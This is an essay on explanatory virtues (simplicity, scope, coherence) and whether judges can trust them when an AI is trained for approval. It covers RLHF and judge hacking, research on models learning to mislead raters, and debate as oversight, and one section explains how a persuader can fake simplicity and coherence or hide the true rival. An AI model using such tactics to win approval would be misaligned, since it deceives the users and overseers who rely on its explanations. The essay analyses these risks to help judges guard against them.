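# Can human judges trust explanatory virtues when an AI is optimized to persuade them?

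## Explanatory virtues and AI systems trained for approval

Inference to the best explanation means accepting a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than its rivals. Detectives and doctors reason this way, as does anyone who hears scratching behind the stove and concludes that there is a mouse in the house. The philosopher Gilbert Harman named the inference in 1965, but the practice is much older. In *Abductive Reasoning in Science*, Dellsén (2024) cites Lavoisier, who argued for oxygen from the "astonishing simplicity" with which it explained his results, and Darwin, who thought a false theory could hardly explain so many large classes of facts as well as natural selection did.

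People now also get explanations from large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, and developers train these models partly on whether human raters like their answers. Anyone who accepts such an explanation because it is simple and coherent relies on qualities that the training may have rewarded for their own sake. How much that matters depends on what the qualities are and how the training works.

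### What makes an explanation look good

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) ("abduction" is another name for the same inference) gives an example set in a shared house. One morning a tenant finds a plate and a cup on the kitchen table, along with breadcrumbs, butter, jam, sugar and an empty milk carton. A housemate may have had a midnight snack and been too tired to clear up, or a burglar may have stopped to eat during a break-in. Either would explain the mess. The tenant concludes that it was the housemate, although nothing on the table rules out a burglar and the tenant has no statistics on who eats there at night.

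Philosophers call the qualities that favor one explanation over another explanatory virtues. One is simplicity, which means needing few causes, assumptions or adjustable parts. A hungry housemate is a simpler explanation than a burglar, who would have had to break in and then sit down to eat. *Systematizing the theoretical virtues* (Keas, 2017) adds that the simpler theory has to explain the same facts as its rival, so leaving facts out doesn't count as simplicity.

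Scope is how much of the evidence an explanation accounts for, and it can pull against simplicity. Suppose the tenant now notices an open window and a missing laptop. The snack still explains the crumbs, but it has nothing to do with the laptop, and the burglary covers everything. A single new fact has reversed the verdict, which can't happen to a valid deduction. (The vocabulary varies from author to author. Zukerman (2024), in *A Brief Summary of Explanatory Virtues*, files explaining more of the observations under "completeness" and keeps "scope" for a theory's reach beyond the observations it was first meant to explain.)

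Fit is how probable an explanation makes the data already observed. Butter and jam on the table are expected after a midnight snack but surprising after a burglary, since few burglars stop to eat. Fit matters only in comparison with rival theories, so a theory can fit well while giving the evidence a low probability. Dellsén imagines a geological theory that puts the chance of an earthquake in a certain city next week at 0.1 percent, when every other theory puts it below 0.00001 percent. If the earthquake happens, the new theory fits more than 10,000 times better than its rivals, even though it also made the earthquake unlikely.

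Good fit is also easy to achieve. In another explanation from the encyclopedia's example, a housemate laid out the dishes to trick the tenant into believing that someone had eaten a snack. A competent faker would put out exactly the right things, so this story fits what is on the table at least as well as a real snack does. The tenant still dismisses it because it is contrived.

Coherence is how well the parts of an explanation support one another and agree with what the judge already believes. Keas treats these as separate virtues, the first internal to the theory and the second a matter of its fit with other well-founded beliefs. The snack explanation does well on both, because the late hour explains the tiredness, the tiredness explains the mess, and the tenant already knows that housemates get hungry. But agreement with existing beliefs is only as reliable as those beliefs. Cabrera, in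 *Inference to the Best Explanation*, notes that most physicists rejected Einstein's 1905 hypothesis of light particles for about twenty years because it conflicted with what they thought they knew about waves.

### Lovely explanations and likely ones

In Harman's account of inference to the best explanation, one starts from the premise that a hypothesis would explain the evidence better than any other hypothesis would, and concludes that it is true. Harman suggested that a better explanation is one that is simpler, more plausible, explains more and is less ad hoc, meaning less adjusted just to get around awkward facts. Harman admitted that the exact nature of these considerations was a problem, but declined to discuss it further.

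Later philosophers weakened Harman's conclusion from "true" to "probably true" in some of the versions that Cabrera collects. Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, also pointed out that scientists sometimes consider all the available explanations and accept none of them. He therefore proposed inferring the best of the available competing explanations "when the best one is sufficiently good". This gives some protection, though imperfect, against choosing the best of several false explanations.

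Lipton's more lasting contribution was to distinguish two meanings of "best." The best explanation could be the likeliest, the one most probably correct, or the loveliest, the one that would give the most understanding if it were correct. An explanation can easily be likely without being lovely, or lovely without being likely. Saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power" is almost certainly right but explains next to nothing. A conspiracy theory that ties together everything in the news would be lovely, but it is usually not at all likely.

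Lipton thought the "best" explanation had to mean the loveliest one, because telling people to infer the likeliest hypothesis doesn't tell them how to recognize it. On this account, people use loveliness as a guide to likeliness. That is a claim about how people judge, and Lipton treated whether judging this way leads them to true conclusions as a separate problem, the problem of justification.

Elliott, in *Inference to the Best Explanation and the New Size Elitism*, argues that the familiar virtues don't measure how much a hypothesis would explain if it were true, and that Harman and Lipton both conflated the two. One of Elliott's cases is a creationist proposal that light has been slowing down since the creation, which is meant to explain how light from very distant stars could have reached the earth in a universe less than 10,000 years old. If true, the proposal would explain the visible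 stars as well as the standard account does, but it is implausible given everything else people know. Elliott would still use the virtues to choose between theories, but would stop appealing to how well a theory would explain if true.

### How training comes to aim at a judge

The tenant in the kitchen worked out the explanation alone, but most explanations come from somebody else. Some philosophers hold that trusting another person's word is an inference to the best explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Jonathan Adler, who holds that the best explanation of why someone asserts something is normally that they believe it for responsible reasons and want the hearer to believe it too. When a language model makes the assertion, a full explanation of why it did so has to include its training.

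Much of that training involves a judge, the person or model that decides whether to accept an answer. Approval training trains a model to produce outputs that human raters, or a model of their ratings, score highly. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) describes in three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

Developers first fine-tune a raw language model on examples of questions with answers, so that it replies to a question where it would otherwise just carry on the text. Then they collect preferences. People read competing answers to the same prompt and pick the one they like better, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. In the usual version, the Bradley–Terry model, every answer gets a score *r*, and the predicted probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B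 is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If the two answers have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A one-point lead gives answer A about a 73 percent chance, and a two-point lead about 88 percent. In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

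In this procedure, an answer's truth affects its reward only through the raters' judgments. An error lowers the reward if raters notice it and mark it down, but if they miss it, a fluent wrong answer can outscore a clumsy right one. Lambert describes the reward signal as "at best a proxy objective".

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three quantities that people often treat as one. The first is the reward developers want to maximize, such as the correctness of an answer, which usually takes experts with no time limit to establish. The second is the rating one person gives, typically in a hurry. The third is the score from an automated model that stands in for the human rater, and the training algorithm directly maximizes only this score. Because developers build the model from human ratings, it inherits the raters' weaknesses,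 including their preference for assertive, flattering or wordy answers.

RLHF is no longer the only training a model receives after its initial training on text. Lambert also describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is used for tasks like mathematics where a program can check the result, so a persuasive wrong answer earns no reward. Many explanations cannot be checked this way. The judge can also be a language model, as in the training that Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) study in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They expect that developers could naturally use each generation of models to judge the next. They list flattery, bragging and misleading the user among the behaviours that such training tends to reward by mistake. Winning a judge's acceptance through the judge's errors instead of through correct answers is called judge hacking.

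Detecting it requires looking at the wrong answers separately. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. If a model gives 100 answers, 60 right and 40 wrong, and the judge accepts 55 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones, approval is 65 percent and the false-positive rate is 10 out of 40, or 25 percent. Suppose that after further training the model still gets 60 right, and the judge still accepts 55 of those but now accepts 20 of the wrong ones. Approval has risen to 75 percent, which looks like progress, but the false-positive rate has doubled to 50 percent. Wen and colleagues therefore report approval, correctness and the false-positive rate separately.

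### Consultancy and debate

Raters miss more when the work is beyond their ability. Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI systems on work that their supervisors cannot easily check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes this as a training problem, since developers need a reliable reward signal even where human supervision is scarce or less capable than the system being trained.

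The simplest set-up is consultancy, in which one AI argues to the judge for one answer and nobody argues against it. Researchers use it mainly as a baseline. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the consultant argues for the correct answer with 50 percent probability and for a wrong one otherwise. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) uses the same probability but replaces the human judge with a language model weaker than the consultant it questions.

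Ordinary chatbot users are in much the same position. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a consultancy, where a single model argues for an answer and a less capable judge questions it. But commercial chatbots aren't assigned the wrong answer half the time, as models in laboratory consultancies are, so laboratory error rates are weak evidence of how often users go wrong. The experiments can still show how well people spot a bad argument when they get one.

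*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes adding an opponent. In its zero-sum game, two AI systems see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks the winner. In the paper's example, about where to go on vacation, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge could favour either destination depending on when they stopped listening. The debate follows a single line of objection and reply rather than covering everything relevant to the choice, such as the beaches or the weather in February. The proposal relies on strong opponents to pick the line that decides the question.

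The scheme depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They add that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

### Three ways to get a persuasive AI

An AI system can end up arguing persuasively for quite different reasons, and findings about one such system need not carry over to another.

In some experiments, researchers prompt a model to defend an assigned answer, or even to deceive the reader, without training it further. These experiments show what a model can do when instructed. Wen and colleagues complain that in much of the research on misleading AI, researchers produced the behaviour deliberately, through prompts, doctored training data or flawed rewards, and then assumed that their conclusions would hold for models that nobody had set up to mislead.

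A model trained for approval has no such instruction. Its developers want correct and helpful answers, but training it to earn high ratings can also make it good at convincing people of wrong ones. Wen and colleagues call this unintended sophistry.

A model trained to beat an opponent earns its reward at that opponent's expense. In Kenton and colleagues' set-up, a single model learns both to generate solutions to mathematics problems and to criticize them. A weaker model judges each exchange eight times. If six of the eight votes go to the generator, the generator receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The critic can gain as much by persuading the judge that a correct solution is wrong as by exposing a real mistake.

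Researchers can stage a debate between two models without having trained either one against an opponent. If they have only instructed the models to argue, their findings are about models instructed to persuade, whatever the format.

Nobody designed the midnight snack hypothesis in the kitchen example to persuade the tenant. Selection for persuasiveness means choosing explanations, or training the AI that produces them, by whether the judge accepts the explanations rather than by whether they are true. Suppose that in ordinary life some virtue, say simplicity, is more common in true explanations than in false ones. Among explanations selected for persuasiveness, is it still more common in the true ones, and by enough for a judge to rely on it?

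## Whether the virtues indicate truth, and what selection for persuasion changes

Philosophers disagree about whether simplicity, scope and coherence make an explanation more likely to be true, even when nobody has chosen the explanation to please a judge. Each position sets conditions under which these virtues indicate truth, and a persuader can violate most of those conditions.

### Deriving the virtues from probability

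Bayes' rule is the standard way to calculate how far evidence should change a belief. The probability of a hypothesis H after someone observes evidence x is proportional to the prior, which is how probable H was beforehand, multiplied by the likelihood, which is how probable H makes the evidence. The word "explanation" doesn't appear in the rule. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, argue that the explanatory virtues are in there all the same, as parts of the calculation. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, which they break up roughly like this:

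log P(H | x) = Σ log P(xᵢ | H) + log [P(x | H) / Π P(xᵢ | H)] + theoretical virtues + other prior considerations + a constant

Each xᵢ is a single fact. The sum over single facts, called descriptiveness, measures how well H predicts each fact on its own. The next term, co-explanation, measures how much better H predicts the facts together than separately. Suppose a midnight snack leaves butter on the kitchen table half the time and jam half the time, but leaves both 40 percent of the time, because people who make toast tend to want both. If the butter and jam were unrelated, both would be there only 25 percent of the time. Descriptiveness covers the butter and the jam individually, and co-explanation accounts for the further factor of 1.6 for the combination. The two terms add up to fit, which is the logarithm of P(x | H).

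The remaining terms don't depend on the data. One is simplicity, which the calculation needs because people can nearly always improve fit by adding another parameter, exception or mechanism. Two others, power and unification, are the average descriptiveness and co-explanation that H would achieve if it were true. A powerful theory makes definite predictions, and a unifying one ties many facts together.

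On this account people go wrong when they give one term too much weight. Wojtowicz and DeDeo's main example is the conspiracy theory. It accounts for stray facts that the official story leaves out, and it connects everything through the motives and meetings of the conspirators, so it does very well on descriptiveness, co-explanation and unification. It also looks simple at first. The complexity arrives later, when its defenders have to explain the contrary evidence and the cover-up. (Some conspiracy theories do turn out to be true, as Wojtowicz and DeDeo point out.)

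The derivation gives the virtues some justification, but simplicity enters through the prior, and the probability calculus doesn't supply priors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that for mainstream Bayesians, any set of priors that obeys the axioms of probability is as good as any other. Someone who expects the world to be complicated can therefore decline to give simpler explanations a higher prior without violating those axioms.

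A theory with more scope can be less likely to be true. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that a better explanation has to be more informative, and that a more informative theory can't be more likely to be true because it has more ways of being false. According to the encyclopedia, this is obvious only when one theory is an extension of the other. Special relativity and Lorentz's ether theory make the same predictions, and special relativity doesn't have more ways of being false, but most people think it explains those predictions better. Still, extensions are common in persuasion. "A housemate had a snack" is more probable than "a housemate came home late from a party, hungry, and had a snack", although the longer version is the better story. Wojtowicz and DeDeo suggest that valuing co-explanation too much can lead to the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate a detailed description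 as more probable than one of its own parts.

### The best of a bad lot

Inference to the best explanation selects from the explanations that somebody has thought of. If the true one isn't among them, the selected explanation is only "the best of a bad lot", as van Fraassen put it in 1989. To trust it, people have to assume that they are predisposed to think of the right explanation, and van Fraassen found no reason to think that anyone is. Cabrera adds that the problem is easiest to see when fitting curves to data, since infinitely many equations pass through any finite set of points.

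One reply is to add "none of the above" to the list, which guarantees that the list contains a truth. But "none of the above" makes no definite predictions, so nobody can say how well it explains anything. The philosopher Theo Kuipers proposed a more modest conclusion, that the winner is closer to the truth than the other explanations on the list. This is much safer, but it gives up what most people wanted from the inference. Others, including Stathis Psillos and Peter Lipton, answer that background knowledge removes the implausible candidates before the comparison starts. Cabrera grants that the background knowledge could be defective, but thinks every other kind of non-deductive inference would then fail too.

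In *There Are No Bad Lots*, Davey defends the inference by changing its premise. The first case is another messy kitchen, in an apartment with two roommates. The narrator is on bad terms with one of them and concludes in a rage that this roommate made the mess, without considering that the other might have done it. The usual rule permits this conclusion because the accusation is plausible enough and the narrator has no rival hypothesis in mind, although the evidence doesn't favour either roommate. Requiring a minimum number of hypotheses wouldn't help, since an angry person could think of seven before considering the other roommate.

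Davey answers that the winning explanation must be the best of all the *easily available* ones, including any a person would have thought of in a calmer minute or learned by asking a physicist friend standing nearby. The angry narrator hasn't met that condition.

A harder case is a search for Bigfoot in a forest that nobody knows much about. The searcher looks by day and night, in summer and winter, leaves hidden cameras, and finds nothing. The best available explanation seems to be that no Bigfoot lives there. But the searcher has kept running into surprises in the forest and has little idea what else lives there, so it seems too early to believe that conclusion. This looks like a counterexample because the searcher has been diligent. Davey replies that someone too ignorant to expect the conclusion to survive further searching is also too ignorant to be justified in ranking it as the best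 explanation. On this view, justified belief always requires some reason to think that more evidence won't overturn the conclusion.

This saves the rule but makes it much harder to use. Many people who feel they have found the best explanation won't have satisfied Davey's premise, and they may not know it.

If a persuader supplies the list of explanations, it can leave out the true one and set the favoured one beside two or three weak rivals, so that the judge compares them honestly and still gets the wrong answer. Lipton's condition that the winner be "sufficiently good" offers little protection, because the persuader can look for a false explanation that meets it. Asking the same persuader for more candidates doesn't help much either. By Davey's standard the judge isn't justified, since an independent adviser could have named the missing rival at once. Someone who overlooks the other roommate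 out of anger will think of them once the anger wears off, but a judge who never hears about a rival explanation may never think of it.

### Whether explaining counts as evidence

Some philosophers think that explanation contributes nothing to these inferences. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton (2021) examined a series of famous scientific cases, looking for the feature of a good explanation that earns it support, and didn't find one. Instead, Norton found in each case that the competing hypotheses had problems.

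According to Norton, scientists first prefer one hypothesis because its rivals contradict the evidence or carry an "evidential debt", meaning that they need further assumptions for which nobody has evidence. The creationist proposal that light has been slowing down carries such a debt. Scientists then move from "better than these rivals" to "best" by assuming that no other hypothesis could do better. Norton calls this second step fragile. Scientists often leave it unstated, and it commonly rests on trust that theorists were inventive enough to think of every serious candidate.

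Lipton's main example was Ignaz Semmelweis, who worked in a Vienna maternity hospital in the 1840s. Far more women died of childbed fever in one division of the hospital than in the other. Semmelweis noticed that doctors came to deliveries from autopsies only in the deadlier division. When the doctors there began to disinfect their hands with chloride of lime, the difference in deaths disappeared. In Norton's reading, Semmelweis found the one circumstance that differed and changed it. One can add that the material on the doctors' hands explained the deaths, but the argument was complete without it.

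Norton also complains that philosophers rely too much on examples of human action, such as bootprints in fresh snow, where the right explanation is obvious and no rival is a serious contender. The midnight snack is such an example. It makes inference to the best explanation look easier than it is in science, where most of the effort goes into ruling out the alternatives. Norton takes the same view as Timothy Day and Harold Kincaid, who wrote of appeals to the best explanation that "it is the substantive assumptions that do the real work."

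Roche and Sober, in *Explanatoriness is evidentially irrelevant*, make the case in terms of probability. Let O be an observation, H a hypothesis, and E the statement that H would explain O if both were true. They claim that

P(H | O and E) = P(H | O).

Roche and Sober argue that once someone knows an observation O, learning that a hypothesis H would explain O doesn't change the probability of H. In their example, researchers take a large group of people who developed lung cancer after the age of 50 and count how many had smoked at least 10,000 cigarettes before that age. The count gives a good estimate of the probability that a patient with lung cancer was a heavy smoker. Learning that the smoking, if there was any, would explain the cancer doesn't change that estimate. The estimate would also be the same if the statistician R. A. Fisher had been right that a gene causes both the cancer and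 the craving for cigarettes, in which case smoking wouldn't explain the cancer at all. Roche and Sober think the two theories can be told apart, but by a new observation, such as cancer rates falling after people stop smoking, which would count against the gene.

In reply, Lange (2023) contends in *A false dichotomy in denying explanatoriness any role in confirmation* that the argument fails and that explanatoriness has a special role in confirmation. McCain and Poston, in *The Evidential Impact of Explanatory Considerations*, argue that explanatory considerations can make a probability more resilient, or less likely to shift with new evidence, even if they don't change its value. Suppose one person has seen five heads in ten tosses and another knows how the mint balanced the coin. Both may put the chance of heads at 50 percent, but three more heads should substantially change only the first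 person's estimate.

*Explanatory Inference Un-Locke-d* concedes more. It accepts Roche and Sober's equation and argues that the virtues can justify a belief without making it more probable. Suppose that either Jake or Barbara stole a phone, and the only evidence is that men steal phones ten times as often as women. The probability that Jake did it is about 91 percent, yet many people would hesitate to believe it. If the evidence for the 91 percent were instead that the phone's owner had incriminating photographs of Jake, belief would seem fine, because the theft would now make sense. This may well describe how people form beliefs, but it's more of a hazard for a judge who wants to know whether an explanation is true, since a persuader could supply a motive that leads the judge to believe the explanation without making it more probable.

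Roche and Sober's example also works well because it has very good frequency data, which the tenant in the kitchen lacks. The encyclopedia describes a view on which people without such data use explanatory quality as a rough guide to priors and likelihoods they couldn't otherwise estimate. Roche and Sober's equation doesn't rule this out. If a source's simple explanations are true more often than its complicated ones, simplicity is a useful sign of truth in explanations from that source, but how useful it is can change if the source changes.

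### What selection does to a sign

The strength of a sign is its likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which it appears with true explanations divided by the rate at which it appears with false ones. If the ratio is 1, the judge learns nothing from the sign. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 percent of true explanations look simple to the judge and 40 percent of false ones do. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.4 = 2. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by this ratio, so even odds become 2 to 1, and the judge should be about 67 percent confident that a simple-looking explanation is true.

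Suppose a persuader now supplies the false explanations. The persuader can think of five, each with the same independent 40 percent chance of looking simple, and presents a simple-looking one if there is one. All five look complicated with probability 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent, so the persuader succeeds 92 percent of the time. True explanations still come from someone who just states them, and 80 percent of those look simple. The ratio falls to 0.8 / 0.92 = 0.87, which makes looking simple slight evidence that an explanation is false, and the judge's confidence in a simple-looking explanation should fall to 46 percent.

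The honest side may also get to choose. If it can pick from five independent ways of presenting the truth, each with an 80 percent chance of looking simple, at least one will look simple 99.97 percent of the time. The truth then regains a very small advantage, with a ratio of about 1.08, and the judge should be 52 percent confident.

| Explanations to choose from | False side has a simple-looking one | Ratio and belief if only the false side chooses | Ratio and belief if both sides choose |
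|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 2.00, 67% | 2.00, 67% |
| 2 | 64% | 1.25, 56% | 1.50, 60% |
| 3 | 78% | 1.02, 51% | 1.27, 56% |
| 5 | 92% | 0.87, 46% | 1.08, 52% |
| 10 | 99% | 0.80, 45% | 1.01, 50% |

In general, if the sign appears in a share p of true explanations and a share q of false ones, and the honest side has m to choose from while the persuader has n, the ratio is

[1 − (1 − p)^m] / [1 − (1 − q)^n].

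In a hypothetical case, a judge knows nothing about the persuader and accepts any explanation that looks simple. With one explanation per side, the judge accepts 80 percent of true explanations and 40 percent of false ones, or 60 percent overall. When the persuader can choose from five false explanations, the judge accepts the false one 92 percent of the time, and overall approval rises to 86 percent. The judge is still 67 percent confident in each explanation it accepts, but only 46 percent of them are true.

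These results assume that the judge can check only whether an explanation looks simple, and that the persuader knows what the judge will find simple. They also assume that the five false explanations are independent, whereas real ones are often variants of one another. If either all five looked simple or none did, the persuader would gain nothing from having five to choose from, and the ratio would stay at 2. The five honest presentations are probably even less independent, because they all have to describe the same facts. Finally, the results assume that true and false are equally common at the start, as in the consultancy experiments.

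The most important assumption is that the persuader has to argue for the false answer. Suppose instead that the persuader doesn't care which answer wins, and picks a simple-looking explanation from five candidates that each have an even chance of being true. A simple-looking pick is then true 67 percent of the time, as before. Overall, the persuader's explanations are true 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a candidate picked at random, so choosing explanations by a feature that correlates with truth isn't harmful in itself.

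Approval training partly resembles both cases. When the model can produce the true explanation, rewarding simplicity may help bring it out. When the question is too hard for the model, all of its candidates are false, and training favors the most appealing one, as the persuader does. Training can also change the candidates. If a model learns to write false explanations that look simple 80 percent of the time, the ratio falls to 1 even when it writes only one explanation. Researchers have measured this kind of collapse.

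A virtue is still good evidence of truth when it is hard to fake. Suppose 80 percent of true explanations had some virtue and only 1 percent of false ones did. A persuader with five false explanations to choose from would find one with the virtue about 5 percent of the time. A true explanation would then be about 16 times as likely to show the virtue, and a judge who started at even odds could still be 94 percent confident that an explanation showing it was true.

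Asking for several virtues at once helps in the same way. If three independent virtues each have the original rates of 80 percent in true explanations and 40 percent in false ones, all three appear together in 51 percent of true explanations and 6 percent of false ones, a ratio of 8. Against a persuader with five candidates, the ratio is still 1.8, and a judge's belief in the explanation should be 65 percent. With twenty candidates, the ratio drops to 0.7. The protection therefore depends on how many candidates the persuader is willing to generate, and a language model can write twenty with little compute.

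### How to fake simplicity, scope and coherence

How simple an explanation is depends on the language it is stated in. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this in the 1950s with an invented word, "grue". An object is grue if it is examined before a certain date and is green, or if it is not examined before that date and is blue. If the date is still in the future, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they make different predictions about emeralds first examined after the date.

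Counting words or conditions can't settle which hypothesis is simpler until people have agreed on a vocabulary. "Grue" seems more complicated to English speakers because its definition mentions a date. But people who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which swaps the two colours, would have to define "green" as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise, so "green" would seem strange to them.

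Wojtowicz and DeDeo describe a less exotic version, in which doctors compare explanations of a patient's condition using temperature and blood oxygen. If the doctors switched to a quantity equal to temperature minus oxygen, one of the explanations would lose co-explanation and gain descriptiveness, but its total would stay the same. The switch would affect a judge who was impressed by co-explanation in particular, but not one who did the whole calculation.

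How simple an explanation looks depends partly on the words used to state it. In ordinary life this seldom causes trouble, probably because people share a vocabulary that nobody designed to win a particular argument, but a persuader can design one for that purpose. Ten separate and doubtful assumptions look like a single cause once they have a name. For example, "it was all driven by institutional capture" sounds simpler than a list of who did what. To compare the simplicity of two explanations, a judge has to restate both in the same terms, preferably terms that neither author chose, and count the assumptions in each.

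Scope can be gained in a different way, by adding adjustable parts to an explanation. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass exactly through any ten data points, so the fit is no achievement. Paul Thagard, whose criteria for good explanations Norton examines, wanted the best explanation to cover more classes of facts and to need fewer auxiliary assumptions, but he had no rule for trading one against the other.

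Statisticians have rules for this. The Akaike information criterion, one of the measures that Wojtowicz and DeDeo mention, penalizes a model for each parameter. An extra parameter improves the score only if it makes the data more than *e* (about 2.7) times as probable. But using the criterion requires counting the parameters. In a verbal explanation they take the form of exceptions and special circumstances, and the reader sees only those left in the final version. A person who tries many stories on known facts and tells only the one that fits has made adjustments that don't appear in the story.

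A better test is whether an explanation fits a fact that its author didn't have. Einstein was delighted in 1915 to find that general relativity gave the unexplained part of Mercury's orbital motion "without having to posit any special hypothesis at all". Astronomers had known about that motion for decades, so this wasn't a new prediction, but Einstein had no adjustable part he could use to fit it. When the fact is new, a persuader can't select explanations that fit it. Wojtowicz and DeDeo make the related point that predicting the future counts for more than accounting for what people already know, because it is much harder.

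Coherence is evidence of truth only when it comes from independent sources. Suppose one of ten equally likely suspects committed a theft. A witness names the right person 30 percent of the time and otherwise names one of the other nine at random. After hearing this witness, the judge should put the probability of the accused's guilt at 30 percent. If a second witness, equally unreliable but independent of the first, names the same person, the probability rises to 62 percent, and a third such witness raises it to 86 percent. It rises because independent witnesses are unlikely to name the same wrong person by chance.

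The result fails in two cases. If the second and third witnesses only repeat the first, the probability stays at 30 percent. If the witnesses are independent but know nothing, so that each picks out the thief only 10 percent of the time, the probability that the accused is guilty stays at 10 percent however many of them agree. The philosopher Erik Olsson made this point against philosophers who hoped to justify beliefs by their coherence. According to *Against Coherence* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he showed that agreement among independent witnesses supports their story only if each has at least some credibility alone.

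Even with good sources, coherence is a rough guide to truth. In *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, Bovens and Hartmann prove that no ranking of sets of statements by coherence can guarantee that the more coherent set deserves more belief, when the sources are independent and partly reliable and other things are equal. Critics have answered that results like this depend on how the model sets up the sources' independence, so the dispute isn't over.

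Nobody in this dispute thinks coherence is much evidence of truth when one author writes all the parts, as is normal when a language model explains something. The parts agree because the model wrote each one to follow the last, which is also why a good novel is coherent. Asking the same model again adds little, since a second answer from the same training is more like the same witness testifying again than a new witness. Agreement with facts the judge learned elsewhere is better evidence, provided the judge chooses which facts to compare, because a persuader can select the ones that fit its explanation.

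### What a judge who knows about the selection should infer

Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, imagines a clever arguer hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer can say only true things but can leave things out. The arguer points out that the box has a blue stamp, and boxes with diamonds do have blue stamps more often than empty ones. If the buyer updates on every such fact, the arguer can make the buyer believe almost anything by choosing which facts to mention.

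Yudkowsky's solution is to update on the fact that the speaker said something as well as on what they said, because the same true statement can support opposite conclusions depending on how the speaker chose it. For example, a coin is equally likely to favour heads two to one or tails two to one, and someone tosses it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses came up heads. If the speaker had decided beforehand to report those three tosses whatever happened, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If the speaker reports every toss that comes up heads and no others, the remaining seven must have been tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that it favours tails.

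A judge of explanations should likewise use the persuader's rate, not the natural one. If the judge knows that each false explanation is the best of five, the judge should divide 0.8 by 0.92 instead of 0.4. Usually the judge won't be certain. If there is an even chance that the explanation was selected this way, the rate for false explanations is the average of 40 and 92 percent, which is 66 percent. The ratio is then 1.2, and belief should be 55 percent. A judge can make this adjustment without finding a flaw in the explanation, which is useful because a well-chosen one may have no visible flaw.

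If only the false side selects among candidate explanations, a complicated-looking explanation becomes good evidence of truth, because a persuader would usually have found a simpler one. With five candidates, a judge who sees a complicated-looking explanation should be 72 percent confident that it is true. A persuader who foresees this will sometimes present a complicated explanation on purpose. If false explanations look simple as often as true ones do, 80 percent of the time, the judge learns nothing from whether an explanation looks simple or complicated. A fixed rule of distrusting simple explanations is therefore no better than a fixed rule of trusting them.

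The length of an argument is also evidence. In a comment below the essay, Yudkowsky says that the buyer's confidence should rise while the arguer keeps producing points, then drop sharply at the word "Therefore", because the buyer then learns that there are no more. A short list of signs from someone with every reason to give a long one suggests that the box is empty. This works only if the arguer could run out of points, and a language model can invent them as needed.

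None of this justifies ignoring an argument because its author wanted to persuade. Yudkowsky warns against using "that argument was filtered" as an excuse to dismiss unwelcome evidence. A fact selected to persuade, like the blue stamp, is still evidence, and people who know a subject well have usually heard the best points on their own side, so an opponent's selection hides little from them. The danger is greatest for someone new to the question who hears only one side, as many chatbot users do.

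Courts deal with the problem by hearing from two clever arguers, so that somebody has a motive to present each piece of evidence. Yudkowsky thinks this is almost as good as one curious inquirer when there are only two boxes. It works less well for questions with many sides or answers that aren't obvious. If the diamond is in a third box that neither arguer is arguing for, the judge can compare their cases carefully and still choose from a bad lot.

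## Experiments on how people judge simple, broad and coherent explanations

The hypothetical judge in the calculation accepted any explanation that looked simple. Psychologists have found that real people judge explanations less crudely. Most of their experiments used explanations that nobody had selected for persuasiveness, so the results are a baseline. They also show mistakes that people make even when nobody is trying to persuade them, which a persuader could exploit.

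### One disease or two

In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) asked students to imagine they were doctors on the planet Zorg. An alien called Treda has sore minttels (an invented body part) and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms. Morad's disease causes only the soreness, a Humel infection causes only the spots, and nothing else causes either symptom. When asked for the most satisfying explanation, 96 percent of the students chose Tritchet's syndrome alone.

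That result means little by itself, because if all three diseases are about equally rare, catching one is more likely than catching two. In the next experiment, Lombrozo therefore told 144 students how many aliens in a population of 750 had each disease. The single disease always had 50 cases, while the other two had anywhere from 50 to more than 600. For example, if the diseases occur independently, and one of the two has 250 cases and the other 220, then about 250 × 220 / 750 = 73 aliens have both. Compared with the 50 cases of the single disease, that makes two diseases the more likely explanation by about 3 to 2.

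Each student saw one set of numbers. In a third experiment, 108 other people watched aliens test positive or negative on a screen instead of seeing totals. For five of the eight conditions, the table shows the share of people who chose the single disease.

| Cases of the two other diseases | Odds, one disease to two | Chose one disease, numbers on paper | Chose one disease, cases on screen |
|---|---|---|---|
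| 50 and 50 | 15:1 | 94% | 96% |
| 195 and 214 | 9:10 | 89% | 59% |
| 250 and 220 | 2:3 | 61% | not run |
| 268 and 280 | 1:2 | 67% | 56% |
| 610 and 620 | 1:10 | 39% | 41% |

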